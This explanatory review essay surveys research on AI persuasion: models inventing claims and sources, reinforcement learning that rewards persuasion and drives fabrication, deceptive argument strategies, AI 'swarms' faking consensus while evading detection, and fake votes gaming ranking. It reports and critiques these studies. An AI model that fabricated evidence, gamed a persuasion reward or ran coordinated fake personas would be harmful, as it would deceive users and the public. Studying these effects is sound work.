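Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the view that false claims are a by-product of supplying more claims, and need not be more persuasive than true ones. They give two reasons. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. And when they told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it persuaded people no better than when they told it simply to use information.

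The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The two groups of participants heard nearly the same mix of true and false claims, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference in persuasiveness. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* states in its subheading that AIs are equally persuasive when telling the truth or lying, but this test can't establish that.

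If the by-product explanation is right, and persuasion depends on the number of relevant claims rather than on their falsity, a model that knows more true facts could be both persuasive and accurate. Some of the results support this. Among the open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning improved accuracy without making the models less persuasive. But larger commercial models were not always more accurate. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released more than two years earlier.

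Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI's ability to produce information almost instantly might let it surpass even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later made that comparison directly.

### Chatbots and voters

A companion study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*), tested the same kind of persuasion in experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. The effects on their preferences were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts.

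Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that in the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. The scale measured how people rated the candidates, and most shifts of that size would not change a committed voter's choice. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would occur in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). A covert agent might meet less resistance, but it would have to find people willing to talk about politics for six minutes.

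The chatbots again relied on factual claims, some of them wrong. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that accuracy was a particular problem when the chatbots supported right-wing positions, even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. They attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge. That fits the idea that models run out of good facts, because a model that has learned fewer facts in favour of one side will run out sooner when it argues for that side.

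Checking each claim would not catch every misleading argument. David Rand, a senior author on both studies, told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A chatbot could tell the residents of Marlow Falls that lead harms children's brains, that old pipes can release it and that the treatment plant has a new owner. Even if all of this were true, a resident who never heard about the monthly tests would still end up with a false belief about the water.

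### Training a model to persuade

The chatbots in these experiments invented claims without being told to. This tendency becomes much stronger when a model's training rewards only persuasion. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high score.

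The researchers turned 1,221 historical criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game. One model played the prosecutor and another played a juror, who reported a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's score was the juror's final probability minus the starting probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so they could treat any evidence with no basis in the list as fabricated.

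One of the cases concerned Francis Smith, who was accused of murdering Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith in 1804, during a local panic about a ghost. The evidence included rumours of the ghost and a warning to Millwood about his white clothes. One fabricated claim was "No one reported seeing a phantom on the night of January 3rd." The evidence contained no such statement, though it sounds like something from a court record.

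Wei and colleagues trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. When a juror started with a 10 per cent probability of conviction, training raised the average shift in that probability from 49 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 37 to 86 for the other. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. Although the training covered only trials, the models also fabricated more when they played a seller describing a house or a nutritionist advising a patient.

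In 8,800 games, logical arguments were among the strategies most closely associated with a larger shift, but so were false information and misrepresentation. The scoring did not depend on whether a method was honest, and the models drifted towards whatever worked and was easy to find. After training, one of the models used false information in 73 per cent of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against a sceptical one.

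The models did not always recognise their own fabrications. Wei and colleagues presented claims the models had invented and asked them whether each was a true fact about the case. As training went on, the models became worse at spotting the same false claims. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the prosecutor's argument than when asked separately. Some of the fabrication therefore looks more like error than deliberate deception, although a listener would be misled either way.

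Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they still used nearly as many forbidden strategies as before. Describing those strategies in the instructions helped only until the training for persuasion overrode them. Deducting 0.3 points from the prosecutor's score for each forbidden strategy worked better, reducing the average number of such strategies by more than half. But with this penalty, the models' persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter, and pressure tactics fell more than false or distorted evidence did.

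No human heard the arguments, which is an important limitation of these results. The prosecutors learned what convinced one model, and models defer to authority in their own ways. The same model played the juror and labelled the strategies, so its blind spots could affect both measurements. *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (Bozdag and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that trained persuaders turned to fabricated citations, but its audience was also made up of models. The two studies are good evidence about what this kind of training does to a model, but not about how people would respond.

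### Information, appearance and invention

Suppose a third of the houses in Marlow Falls have lead pipes, and a campaign wants the council to replace the pipes. Its message, "According to the county health department, a third of houses have lead pipes," might persuade people because the information is true and relevant, because the message looks well sourced, or because somebody invented a source to fit the argument. Showing different versions of the message to randomly chosen readers would separate these effects.

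| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| "A third of houses have lead pipes", against no message | The effect of accurate information |
| The same sentence with the town's real pipe survey named as the source, against the sentence alone | The effect of looking well sourced |
| The same sentence attributed to an invented institute, against the version that names the survey | Whether readers discount a false source |
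| "Two thirds of houses have lead pipes", attributed to the invented institute, against the true sentence with the real survey | What the campaign gains by lying |

Readers who don't look up the source can't tell an invented institute from a real one, so the two should be about equally persuasive if they sound equally reputable. Lying helps a campaign mainly by letting it choose a more alarming number and a more impressive source. Hovland and Weiss could not measure the effect of naming a source, because all their articles named one.

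*Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of lying. The researchers analysed 3,360 deceptive arguments by four families of models and grouped their tricks into eight strategies. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote new arguments of 250 to 300 words on ten subjects, such as lab-grown meat and self-driving cars. Each of the 602 participants read one argument on each subject and rated their agreement before and after on a seven-point scale. Eight groups each saw a single deceptive strategy, a ninth saw several combined, and a control group saw arguments that used only true facts.

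Two of the strategies involve sources. "Information manipulation" means inventing facts or presenting real ones selectively. Yeo and colleagues give the example of a statistic about counterfeit medicines attributed to "a recent WHO report". "Authority misuse" means inventing credentials or endorsements, or quoting experts out of context. In their example, a Nobel laureate praises AI companions and 500 experts sign a statement of support.

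When the argument opposed what people already thought, information manipulation moved them towards it in 69.7 per cent of cases, compared with 39.7 per cent for authority misuse. Information manipulation changed opinions significantly more than the true facts did. So did "uncertainty exploitation", which keeps a claim vague and challenges the other side to disprove it. Yeo and colleagues report no such advantage for authority misuse, or for appeals to social norms, the strategy closest to an appeal to consensus.

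The comparison with true facts is the most informative. Yeo and colleagues also emphasise that several strategies worked much better on people who disagreed than on people who already agreed. Some of this difference would appear even if the arguments had no effect, because random variation in people's answers tends to bring extreme ratings back towards the middle. People who already agree strongly also have little room to move further up a seven-point scale.

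The experiment suggests that people find invented evidence more convincing than invented endorsements. But the invented evidence often came with a source attached, so sources may have contributed to its effect. For example, a false statistic attributed to the World Health Organization is both information and an authority cue, and the experiment did not present the statistic alone. The result also depends on a small number of texts, since Claude wrote only one argument for each combination of strategy, subject and side. The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which many people had no firm opinion, so the effects may be smaller on more divisive ones.

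Participants who knew more about the subject were less persuaded by invented facts that opposed their views. So were those who scored well on a short test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer. In the water example, an engineer would be harder to mislead than the average resident.

However, readers who doubted a statistic sometimes still found the idea behind it plausible. Yeo and colleagues asked ten people to think aloud as they read. One, who strongly opposed a ban on petrol cars, saw an invented claim that electric vehicles would cut emissions of toxic pollutants by more than 90 per cent. This reader doubted the figure but found the general idea plausible, and moved to a neutral position. Another called a statistic "too absurdly high" but still thought the situation it described was possible. Ten interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that correcting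 a false figure may not restore the opinion a person held before reading it.

### Smaller studies of sources

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested whether a language model is more persuasive in conversation when it can invent statistics. Thirty-three people debated GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and read written arguments on subjects such as space tourism. In some debates, the researchers told the model to use realistic-looking statistics with sources and allowed it to invent them if no real ones existed. It changed people's opinions in its favour 43.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.7 per cent when it was simply told to persuade. The margin of error was about 17 percentage points on each figure, so the experiment could have missed a considerable effect in either direction.

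Another version of the system did better, at 51 per cent. It used one agent to study the person's profile, a second to devise statistics to suit them and a third to write the reply. In one exchange, the second agent proposed a survey by the "Digital Safety Institute" in which 62 per cent of social media users said moderation led to healthier discussion. The reply the participant saw attributed the number only to "a study". That wording still sounds like evidence, but it is safer for a deceiver because it names no source that the reader could look up.

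The better-performing version in the study by Timm and colleagues combined personal data, invented statistics and a private planning stage. Any of these could have made the difference, as could chance, since there were so few participants. The researchers suggest, roughly, that false statistics work when they are tailored to the listener, but they acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of fabricated and genuine statistics.

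In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), participants either read a statement opposing their view or debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. The researchers labelled ten techniques in the debates and checked whether participants' next message showed a change of position. "Source-related inquiry" had the highest rate, with a change following 83 per cent of the messages that used it, compared with 50 per cent for logical appeals.

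The label covers questions that encourage people to consider real organisations or sources, so it is misleading if taken to mean citing evidence. In the published example, the model suggests that an independent organisation could monitor age checks on websites and asks what the participant would look for in one. The participant lists several safeguards and becomes more favourable to the idea. The model cites no evidence, and the participant may have changed position because the question invited them to design a version they could accept.

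Jiang and colleagues also calculated the 83 per cent only for the 73 people whose opinions had changed by the end, which makes every technique look more powerful than it was. Among all participants, those who debated the chatbot changed their opinions only slightly more than those who read the statement, and the difference was not statistically significant. The chatbot also controlled the timing of its questions, which may have come when a person was already starting to change their mind.

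None of these experiments compared the same text with and without a claim of expertise, so they don't show how much the claim itself adds to an argument's persuasiveness. Testing the effect of the invented identities on Reddit would require the same comparison. So far, there is good evidence that factual detail persuades, some evidence that invented detail can persuade more than true detail, and little evidence about how much more persuasive an AI model becomes when it names a source or claims a qualification.

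### Questioning the model

Asking a chatbot to justify a claim is less of a safeguard than it appears. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo and colleagues, 2025), a study of 244 consultants who worked with a language model, found that when consultants challenged the model's analysis, it produced more insistent arguments for that analysis. More argument is useful if the analysis is right, but if it is wrong, the person who tried to check it gets a longer and more elaborate case for the same mistake.

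The finding that the model argued more insistently doesn't prove that the consultants gave way, but it is a reason to check claims outside the conversation. The Old Bailey experiments give another reason, because the models were worse at recognising their own fabrications in the middle of an argument than when asked separately. Asking again in a new conversation may therefore catch some errors that a challenge in the original one would miss. Looking up the cited study is more reliable, because it shows whether the source exists and supports the claim.

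## Can a group of agents make people believe in a consensus?

Suppose a resident of Marlow Falls thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of lead in the tap water, or odds of 1 to 9. She then reads a neighbour's post about a worrying result from a home test kit. If such a post is twice as likely to appear when there is lead as when there isn't, it should double her odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Four more posts from people who tested their own taps independently should each double her odds again, bringing them to 32 to 9, or about 78 per cent.

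If one operator controls all five accounts, their posts count as one witness's report at most. If the operator tested a tap once and reported the result under five names, her estimate should rise only to 18 per cent. If the operator would have posted the same warnings whatever was in the water, the posts are not evidence and her estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

Even a slight suspicion that one operator controls several accounts can greatly weaken the evidence their agreement provides. Suppose each of five independent residents would post a warning 40 per cent of the time if there were lead and 20 per cent of the time if there weren't. All five would post about once in 98 cases with lead and once in 3,125 without, so five warnings multiply the odds of lead by 32. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single operator runs all five accounts and posts warnings regardless, the factor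 falls to about 2, because five independent people would rarely all post. If the residents were twice as likely to post in either case, it would fall only to about 17.

Synthetic consensus works by hiding that the voices are not independent, so readers wrongly count each one as separate evidence. Voices can also be dependent without a dishonest operator. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that each person in a human group is a separate source of knowledge, but anyone can set up several agents on the same data. The number of those agents that agree then has no bearing on whether they are right.

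### The argument about malicious swarms

The best-known warning about synthetic consensus is an article in *Science* by 22 researchers, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that need little human oversight, can work across several platforms, keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, and adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond.

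Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same material on a schedule. Platforms could catch them by looking for accounts whose activity was too similar to be independent. A swarm's varied wording, slang and posting times would hide many of these signs of coordination from both readers and detection software.

Schroeder and colleagues worry more about false agreement than about any single false claim. In their account, a swarm of agents plants the same story in communities that normally have little in common, and the agents like one another's posts. People see what looks like agreement across political divides and adjust their views to match what their peers seem to think. Some then share the story themselves, so real people add to the apparent consensus. In idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026), co-author Jonas Kunst describes the danger as the collapse of "independent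 voices" when one actor can control thousands of profiles.

This kind of deception is hard to correct by fact-checking, because posts such as "I've stopped giving the kids tap water" and "Same here, we buy bottled now" contain no testable claim about lead. Once people know that swarms exist, they also trust real witnesses less. In the calculation above, a 1 per cent suspicion would make five honest residents much less convincing. Schroeder and colleagues similarly expect that people will mistake some real users for bots, and that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust.

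Much of the article is a forecast. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) did appear in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and fabricated news outlets already exist. But the article presents thousands of personas under one operator, millions of small experiments on what persuades people, and gradual shifts in a community's norms as possibilities. Schroeder and colleagues call their routes to harm "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms reward engagement. Influence operations have used fake personas for years, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still called swarms a "plausible near-future escalation" in October 2026.

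The main historical example in the *Science* article is a covert Twitter campaign run in 2016 by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation. Just 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could overcome. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so it may not have failed entirely. But the figures also suggest that attention was scarce, and cheaper writing doesn't by itself give an operator a larger audience.

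### The same arguments from more agents

To test whether the number of agents affects persuasion, Song and colleagues at the National University of Singapore kept the arguments the same and changed only how many agents presented them. Each of the 93 participants, recruited online, discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. A single agent gave all the arguments, while groups of agents took turns presenting them.

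When people faced three agents who disagreed with them, they moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale. Those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents were not reliably more persuasive than one. Song and colleagues suggest that unanimous opposition from five agents felt coercive and made people resist. That may be so, but with about thirty people in each group, the result could also be due to chance. In Asch's experiments with human groups, conformity also stopped rising at around three opponents, but it did not fall sharply with more.

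Participants who faced several opposing agents felt more pressure to agree, and one compared the group to "mean girls but with AI". But they did not report relying more on the agents' information, and roughly a third found the opposing arguments convincing whether one, three or five agents gave them. This suggests that the extra agents made disagreeing less comfortable without making the arguments seem better supported.

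Part of that discomfort may have come from the separate host agent that ran the discussion, which some participants recalled announcing that the other agents all agreed. A comment thread has no host to single out the reader who disagrees. Even in the experiment, only 1 person facing a single agent, 4 facing three agents and 6 facing five agents said in their own words that they had felt pressure.

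### A majority, a dissenter and a spreading minority

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in the United Kingdom and the United States each join a group chat with three GPT-4o agents, and varied how many of the agents disagreed with the participant. For 41 participants, all three agents disagreed throughout. For another 43, one agent disagreed and two supported them. The remaining 43 also started with one agent against them and two supporting them, but both supporters changed sides, one in the third round of messages and the other in the fourth.

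Each participant discussed a question of value, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip, and a factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". They rated their agreement from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of its four rounds. The agents took sides according to the participant's starting position, so they would argue against correct answers as well as wrong ones.

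On the factual statements, opinions moved most when all three agents disagreed. By the end, this group differed from the lone-dissenter group by about 0.75 standard deviations and from the spreading-minority group by about 1.04, both large differences. On questions of value, the arrangement of the agents made no detectable difference.

However, these figures count movement in either direction. Someone who becomes surer that koalas aren't bears counts the same as someone who becomes less sure. When Lee and Lee accounted for direction, they found no reliable differences between the arrangements within either type of question. On the factual statements, 46 per cent of people facing a majority switched sides at least once, compared with 26 per cent facing a lone dissenter and 37 per cent facing a spreading minority, but those differences could also be due to chance. The experiment is therefore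 better evidence that a unanimous group shifts people's opinions on matters of fact than that it persuades them to agree with it.

The design also confounds the number of opposing agents with the content of the discussion. Three opposing agents give the participant more opposing messages than one does, and the supporters in the other groups supply arguments for the participant's own side. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the arguments constant.

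Lee and Lee also asked whether a persistent dissenter changes minds more deeply than a majority, as some research on human groups suggests. They see signs of this, but the evidence is weak. After each discussion, participants rated how far they had answered against their true beliefs and how far those beliefs had changed. Neither rating differed reliably between the three arrangements.

By the end of the factual discussions, people who had watched the minority spread as supporters changed sides did gain more confidence than those who faced a lone dissenter throughout. In a short companion paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has added any. They warn of "trust laundering", in which people trust a claim because several agents repeat it.

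Unanimity can also make people suspicious, as it did for some participants who faced a majority. One wrote, "It looked coordinated or scripted; why is no one raising a counterpoint?" An operator could try to reduce that suspicion by having one or two agents disagree. But Asch found that a single dissenter greatly weakened a human majority's influence, so a more believable crowd might also be less persuasive.

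### Agreement without any argument

Groups of agents can influence people without giving reasons. In *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026), 72 students at Heidelberg University took a quiz with 23 general-knowledge questions and six statements about economic policy. They answered alone, then again after seeing the choices of three bots. The bots agreed with one another on 20 of the general-knowledge questions and all of the policy statements. They had nicknames and computer-generated faces, but the instructions made clear that they were bots. The experiment took place in 2022 and used simple rules, not a language model, to set the bots' answers.

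On the factual questions, the students' conformity rate was 63.4 per cent. This is the share of initially different answers that they changed to match the bots', minus the share of initially matching answers that they changed to something else. On policy, they moved 22.9 per cent of the distance between their original position and the bots'. The two percentages measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly.

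Following the bots on factual questions was often reasonable. The students had been told that the bots decided about as well as average people, and agreement among three average people is useful evidence if they answered independently. The students' pay depended mainly on accuracy in the second round, and they had only 10 seconds per question, half as long as before. Those who had done worse on their own conformed more, as one would expect if they were looking for information.

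That explanation works less well for economic policy, where no answer was correct and nobody earned money by agreeing. The students still changed their opinions, and it made no detectable difference whether the bots opposed their view or argued for a more extreme version of it. They may have disliked standing out, or they may have treated the bots' agreement as a sign of expertise.

### When agents join a human group

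A swarm on a real platform would be mixed in with people, who also influence one another. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 24 players that mixed people and agents. In each of 40 rounds, players were paired at random and wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned more money the closer the two sentences were in meaning. The researchers varied the share of agents and measured how similar the group's descriptions were at the end.

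| Agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

Chen and colleagues attribute the dip to differences in who adapted to whom. The agents ran on the same model, so their descriptions were similar from the start, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. When three agents were grouped with 21 people, the agents mostly adopted the human way of describing the shape. With eight or twelve agents, two styles competed and neither fully replaced the other. When agents made up three quarters of the group, people adopted the agents' style. The group with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group made up mostly of agents preferred "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

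The agents had no instructions to promote a particular description. They acted as a bloc because they shared a model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the same thing happened with opinions, many unconnected users running the same model could produce a false consensus without anyone planning it.

The exact shape of the curve is much less certain. Judging by the numbers of participants, there was only one group for each share of agents, and groups can settle on different conventions by chance. Another group that was one-third agents, but used a smaller model, reached the same similarity as the group that was three-quarters agents. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's less consistent descriptions, but it could also be ordinary variation between groups. Agreeing on a name for a shape is also very different from forming a belief about drinking water,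 especially when players earn money by matching their partners.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) used a question closer to public debate, whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Participants passed statements around a grid of 25 positions without knowing which of their neighbours' statements came from AI. Opinions ended up less varied in the mixed network of humans and AI, with a spread of 0.20 compared with 0.45 in the human-only network. Statements denying the health risk disappeared from the mixed network.

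But Gaubert and colleagues ran each of those two networks only once, and they call the results preliminary. Their 21 runs with only AI participants had a standard deviation of about 0.3, judging by the published margin of error. If mixed and human networks vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. Participants also had to choose the answer their group would most likely agree with, so the experiment measured what they thought the consensus was rather than what they themselves believed.

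### From the laboratory to a real platform

The closest thing to a field test involved small rewards instead of opinions. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to Reddit users who did not know they were in a study. The awards came from either an account that looked human or one whose message began "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the user's logic, empathy or morals, or explained that the post had won a lottery. The study covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a control group that received nothing.

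None of the awards made people post more over the next 12 hours. Users who received a lottery award from the bot posted slightly less than the control group, but Oda and colleagues did not correct that result for their many comparisons. They also say the experiment may have been too small to detect weak effects. People were more likely to reply privately to the apparent human than to the bot, so at least some of them noticed who the award came from.

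One award from one account does not create an impression of consensus, and the researchers measured activity, not agreement. Their result gives reason to doubt that every easily produced signal of approval changes what people do online. It provides little evidence about whether fifty accounts repeating the same rumour would change what people believe.

| Study | Did participants know they faced AI? | How long did researchers follow them? | Did they change their minds or go along? |
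|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Yes | One session | Opinions moved, with more pressure but no more reliance on information |
| Lee and Lee | Yes | One session | Self-reports did not differ between arrangements |
| *Social Conformity to Bots* | Yes, though 90% did not call the others bots afterwards | One session | Unclear |
| Chen and colleagues | They knew some partners might be AI | One session | People agreed less with the final wording when agents dominated |
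| Oda and colleagues | Half the awards came from a labelled bot | 12 hours for the main tests | Not measured |

Whether participants know they are dealing with agents matters, because a swarm depends on people not knowing. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several agents as the same system repeating itself, and so don't treat their agreement as extra evidence. Someone who thinks five accounts belong to five neighbours has no reason to discount their agreement in this way. Players in the study by Chen and colleagues were also generally less willing to adopt a description they thought an AI had written, except in the group dominated by agents. Experiments with disclosed agents may therefore underestimate how much a hidden swarm would persuade people by seeming to offer independent evidence.

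The same experiments may overestimate social pressure. Their participants had agreed to spend about half an hour in a small group that expected an answer from them. Someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a thread, and nobody will notice that they disagree. A hidden swarm would therefore exert less social pressure but have more of the other advantage, so any estimate of the combined effect is a guess.

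People who go along with an apparent consensus without believing it could still help the agents' operator. A resident who privately doubts the rumour about the water may keep quiet or share it to fit in, and either makes the agreement look more genuine to the next reader. Public behaviour can therefore shift before private opinion does, and a researcher who counts only posts would mistake a change in behaviour for a change in opinion.

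A better test would show people the same arguments from either one or five apparently human accounts, then ask for their views privately that day and again some weeks later. The researchers would then reveal that a single operator ran all five accounts and ask for people's views a third time. People who relied on the number of accounts should move back towards their original view, while those persuaded by the arguments should have less reason to.

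## What do likes, shares and view counts add to a claim?

Engagement counts seem to affect how many people see a claim more than whether those people believe it. High counts often make people somewhat more likely to try, like or share something, though several recent experiments found no such effect. The few experiments that measured belief found small effects or none.

A count can help a claim in three ways. It shows readers that other people liked the post. Platforms also use it in ranking, which is how they decide which posts to show and in what order. And someone can use it as a reward signal to train a language-model agent to write whatever earns the most likes.

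Ranking by popularity rests on the same reasoning as trusting a majority. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains that popularity is an easily measured substitute for quality, and that using it assumes good choices become popular early and then become more visible. This works only if the early votes reflect people's own judgement. The accounts in a swarm can vote as well as post, and voting takes less effort than writing a convincing paragraph.

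### How a few fake votes win real ones

Suppose the Marlow Falls community forum lists ten new posts in order of votes, and 1,000 people visit in a day. Half of them read the post at the top, and 5 per cent read the one at the bottom. One in ten readers of a post votes for it. If the rumour about lead in the water stays at the bottom, 50 people read it and 5 vote for it.

Now suppose the rumour's author uses five fake accounts to vote for it before anyone else arrives. That puts it at the top, where 500 people read it and 50 vote for it. The other posts have fewer readers, so they can't catch up. Even if the moderators delete the five fake votes that evening, the rumour still has 50 real ones.

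So far, the count has not influenced anyone's opinion of the post. If seeing a high count also makes each reader about a third more likely to vote, the rumour gets even more votes.

| | Readers | Real votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the page, count has no effect on readers | 50 | 5 |
| Bottom of the page, count makes readers a third more likely to vote | 50 | About 7 |
| Top of the page, count has no effect on readers | 500 | 50 |
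| Top of the page, count makes readers a third more likely to vote | 500 | About 67 |

These numbers are invented, and fake votes would not move a post on a forum that listed posts by date. But the example shows how votes can matter far more through ranking than as a cue to readers. *Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) describes most disinformation campaigns as using fake accounts to create the appearance of popularity, which becomes real once enough people are deceived. In the forum example, ranking makes the false popularity real even if the vote count deceives nobody.

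### Songs and a single false upvote

The best-known experiment on popularity counts used songs instead of claims. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the band and song names, while others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split the second group into eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting from zero.

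In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who saw no counts. The same song also did better in some worlds than in others. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

In one version of the experiment, the website showed the songs in random order, so the download counts did not affect a song's position. Another version listed the songs from most to least downloaded, and their success became more unequal and less predictable. Position probably added to the effect of the counts, although the layout also changed from a grid to a single column.

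*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that other people's choices affected which songs visitors listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If claims work the same way, a high count leads more people to read a post without making them more likely to believe it. But people can judge a song by listening to it, whereas someone who has read the whole post about lead still can't tell whether it is true, so the count may continue to influence them after they have read it.

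Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect of a single fake vote. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a news site similar to Reddit to receive a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no fake vote. MIT News reported that a fake upvote made the next person to see a comment 32 per cent more likely to upvote it, and raised its average rating by 25 per cent. The 32 per cent figure covers only people who had already reached the comment, so it reflects the influence of the visible vote rather than the comment's ranking.

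False downvotes did no lasting damage, because they attracted enough extra upvotes to cancel out the extra downvotes. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, Muchnik and colleagues attribute this to more people voting on the comments they had altered and to a general preference for upvoting. Watts, who had worked on the song experiment, asked whether that preference was specific to the site.

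A false upvote had an effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news, and the researchers could not say why. An upvote also doesn't show that the voter believed the comment.

### Do counts help false news?

Avram and colleagues studied false news with Fakey, an online game that imitates a social media feed. About 8,600 people played it over 19 months. Half of the articles came from mainstream outlets and half from sources with a record of publishing misinformation. Each article had a random count of likes and shares, up to a million. Players earned points for liking or sharing mainstream articles and for choosing to fact-check unreliable ones.

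Players liked or shared unreliable articles more often, and checked them less often, when the articles showed higher counts. The correlations were 0.97 and −0.97, compared with 0.66 and −0.62 for mainstream articles. Avram and colleagues calculated them from averages for groups of articles with similar counts, so they show how consistently behaviour changed with the count but don't measure the size of the change.

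Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *How many others have shared this?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about counts. They asked 628 Americans to browse a simulated feed of 120 posts and indicate which they would share. Some participants saw random counts of likes and shares, while others saw none. The study's regression results imply roughly these sharing rates:

| | True news | False news |
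|---|---|---|
| Feed without counts | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Feed with counts | 7.4% | 4.8% |

The two studies made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Every player of Fakey saw a count, so Avram and colleagues could compare only high counts with low ones. Epstein and colleagues compared a feed with counts to one without them. Within the feed with counts, they also found that higher numbers increased sharing of true and false news by a similar amount. Displaying counts could therefore improve what people share overall, even though people still share a false post more when its count is inflated.

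Researchers still disagree about whether high counts help unreliable news more than reliable news. Epstein and colleagues found no such difference. They suggest that Avram and colleagues found one because the game in that study kept offering players a fact-check button, which made them think about accuracy. This is plausible, because a player trying to score points has a reason to treat a high count as a sign of reliability, while someone browsing a feed may think it only means that friends would enjoy the post.

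The size of the counts may matter too. From Epstein and colleagues' description, a typical post in their feed seems to have had about 20 likes, far fewer than many articles in the game. Twenty likes could draw attention to a post without implying that the public has vetted it. Epstein and colleagues suggest that counts made people more attentive, but they did not measure attention, and the sharing was hypothetical.

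### Newer experiments

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of popularity counts from that of ranking. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's "popular" page, each with ten posts, and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read. The researchers rotated the order of the posts and hid the counts in some of the screenshots. The odds that someone would pick a post were about 40 per cent lower when it was in sixth to tenth place than when it was at the top, although participants rarely said that position had influenced them.

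The counts did not significantly affect which posts people picked. Neither counts nor position changed how trustworthy people found a post. However, every post in the experiment had already reached Reddit's popular page, so participants may have learned little from the counts that they didn't already assume.

A field experiment also found no detectable effect from counts alone. GitHub is a site where programmers publish software and give "stars" to projects they like. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, randomly selected 100 of 622 new software packages and asked people they knew to star them. For 25 of the 100, they also bought 50 stars each. The typical package among those 25 gained 69 more stars than packages left alone, but downloads did not detectably increase over the next three months. In a separate experiment, they raised the typical package's download count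 from about 20 to 100, again without a detectable effect.

The added stars were too few to put the packages on GitHub's page of trending projects, so the packages were unlikely to benefit from ranking. Programmers also have more reason than most readers to look beyond popularity, because bad software can break their own work, and some know that stars can be bought. Shen and Sood warn that a larger number of fake stars might still work, and that even one company installing malicious software could matter.

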